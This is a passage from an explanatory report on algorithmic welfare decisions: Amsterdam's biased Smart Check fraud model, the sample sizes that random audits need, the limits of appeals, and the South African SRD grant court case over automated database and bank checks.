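Amsterdam first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. The city also tested its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. It then changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and most of the model's nationality bias disappeared.

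The model then screened every new application in a live pilot that lasted about three months in 2023. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model led to more investigations, but they were hardly better at finding problems than those the caseworkers had started. The city shelved the project that November.

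Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not explain why the bias changed direction. The city could not compare the model with its caseworkers during the pilot because the model had replaced them completely. Randomly assigning half of the applications to caseworkers would have provided that comparison.

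The result also depended on how the city defined fairness. It tried to make the model wrongly flag the same share of each group. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch applicants and 33.3% of the non-Dutch applicants. When applicants in two groups make errors at different rates, a model generally cannot equalise both measures, so an agency has to choose one before it sees the results.

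If Amsterdam had stopped after the first stage, it would have approved a model that failed in use. The live pilot exposed some people to unnecessary investigations, but it lasted only months, whereas robodebt ran for about four years. The public register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still describes the model as better than staff at choosing cases.

### How many cases an audit needs

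A chain can pass its trial and go wrong later, for example after a software update. An agency can check for this by investigating a random sample of cases. The sample must be random because auditors who look only where the model finds problems create the feedback loop described earlier.

If a share p of cases contain an error, the chance that a sample of n cases contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding an error, the agency therefore needs

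n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Error rate | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Finding one error shows that errors happen, but not how often. To tell whether the document reader's error rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, the agency needs a larger sample. In 1,000 claims it should expect 10 misread incomes at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If it investigates whenever it finds 16 or more, it will detect the doubling about 84% of the time and raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. Comparing 1,000 incomes with the original payslips takes about 33 hours at two minutes each.

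The agency would learn of a sudden fault sooner if it spread its checks over the year. If it checked 20 claims a week and investigated whenever it found two or more misread incomes, errors at the normal rate would trigger an investigation less than once a year. If an update raised the error rate to 10%, the agency would have about a 60% chance of noticing in any week.

A small sample can also show where errors occur. In the earlier example, all the misreadings came from handwritten payslips, which about a tenth of claimants used. An auditor who found 10 misread incomes and saw that all 10 payslips were handwritten would have a good idea of what to fix.

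These calculations assume that the auditor can find the correct answer. That is easy when the original payslip is in the file. The auditor may have to telephone the claimant to check a link to another person's records, and may need a full investigation to check whether a claim is fraudulent. An agency can therefore audit its reader every week but may be able to audit its scorer only a few times a year.

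### Appeals as protection and as measurement

An appeal can correct a mistake that every earlier check missed. The agency can also learn from appeals how often it makes mistakes, but only if people appeal and the appeals can uncover the truth.

Suppose 5% of the 5,700 wrongly suspended people appeal, and 90% of those appeals succeed. The agency would reverse about 257 suspensions and could report that fewer than 4% of its 7,300 suspensions were overturned, even though 78% were wrong. The 90% success rate would overstate the error rate, for the same reason as the nH Predict figures. The agency would get a better measure by sending the same appeal officers 200 randomly chosen suspensions that nobody had appealed.

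An appeal also fails as a safeguard if the officers who decide it can look only at the data behind the first decision. This is one of the issues in a court case over South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays 370 rand a month to about eight million adults with very little income. The government automatically checks applications against its own databases and the applicant's bank account. These checks seem to use fixed rules rather than trained models.

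The High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) describes errors in both the database check and the bank check. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stay on them after their circumstances change. The bank check counts every deposit as income, even money the applicant is holding for someone else. If the two checks give different results, the bank check prevails, so one mistaken source can be enough to reject someone.

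Applicants could appeal online within 90 days, but the rules did not let them submit new evidence. If the system rejected someone because of money they were holding for a relative, they could not submit a letter from the relative to prove whose money it was. The government conceded in court that this appeal was too narrow.

In *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, Roberts (2026) reports that the two organisations that brought the case told the appeal court that a third of the database checks were wrong and that 99% of appeals failed. The error rate is uncertain. In the High Court case, researchers estimated a similar rate, 35%, from how quickly people change jobs and how old the records were, without checking a sample of rejected applicants. The failure rate for appeals is not evidence that the original decisions were right, because checking the same records again would usually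 give the same answer.

The National Treasury defended the checks, arguing that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud, that the bank check is the most reliable way to establish people's income, and that a wider appeal could correct any mistakes. Judge Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary but found these unreasonable, and thought that people this poor could not wait for an appeal to correct a mistake. In January 2025 the judge declared both automated checks invalid, allowed new evidence on appeal and ordered the government to accept applications in person.

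The government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The legality of the checks therefore remains unsettled.

### Who pays for limits and appeals

The main objection to these measures is that they shift costs and delays onto other people. When the invented agency delays a suspension, taxpayers pay for ineligible claims in the meantime. Once it reaches a cap, cases of real fraud wait in a queue. Claimants who appeal have to collect documents and argue a case to correct the agency's mistake.

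allAfrica's *South Africa* reports a Treasury estimate that the relief grant could cost 74 billion rand a year, instead of about 36 billion, if the High Court's ruling stands. But the ruling also covers the size of the grant and the income limit, so the increase would not come from accurate checks alone. A government that cannot afford to pay everyone who qualifies can change the rules openly. If it saves money through mistaken rejections, the people who lose out are those whose records happen to be wrong.

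Those who favour limits can reply that errors already harm the people least able to bear it. A delay shifts some of that burden to the agency, which can reduce it by improving its models. A family whose benefit stops by mistake may wait weeks, far longer than the five minutes traders wait after pushing a share price to the edge of its band.

That reply is weaker for appeals, because the claimant still has to do the work of appealing. The agency can reduce the burden by accepting evidence over the telephone and by continuing to pay until it decides the appeal. But some ineligible people would then appeal only to delay the end of their payments. If all 1,600 did so and each appeal took six weeks, the agency would pay them another £960,000. It could limit this cost by deciding the clearest cases first. Even a good appeals process may not reassure people. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*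 reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI.

Limits work best where there is a safe way to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failed train, which can halt. For the benefits agency, continuing to pay comes close to this, because a mistake mostly costs money. Child protection has no such option, since a child may be in danger at home and may also suffer from a needless removal. A compulsory delay before every removal could lead to deaths, so the limit has to apply afterwards. Many American states already require a court hearing within days of an emergency removal.
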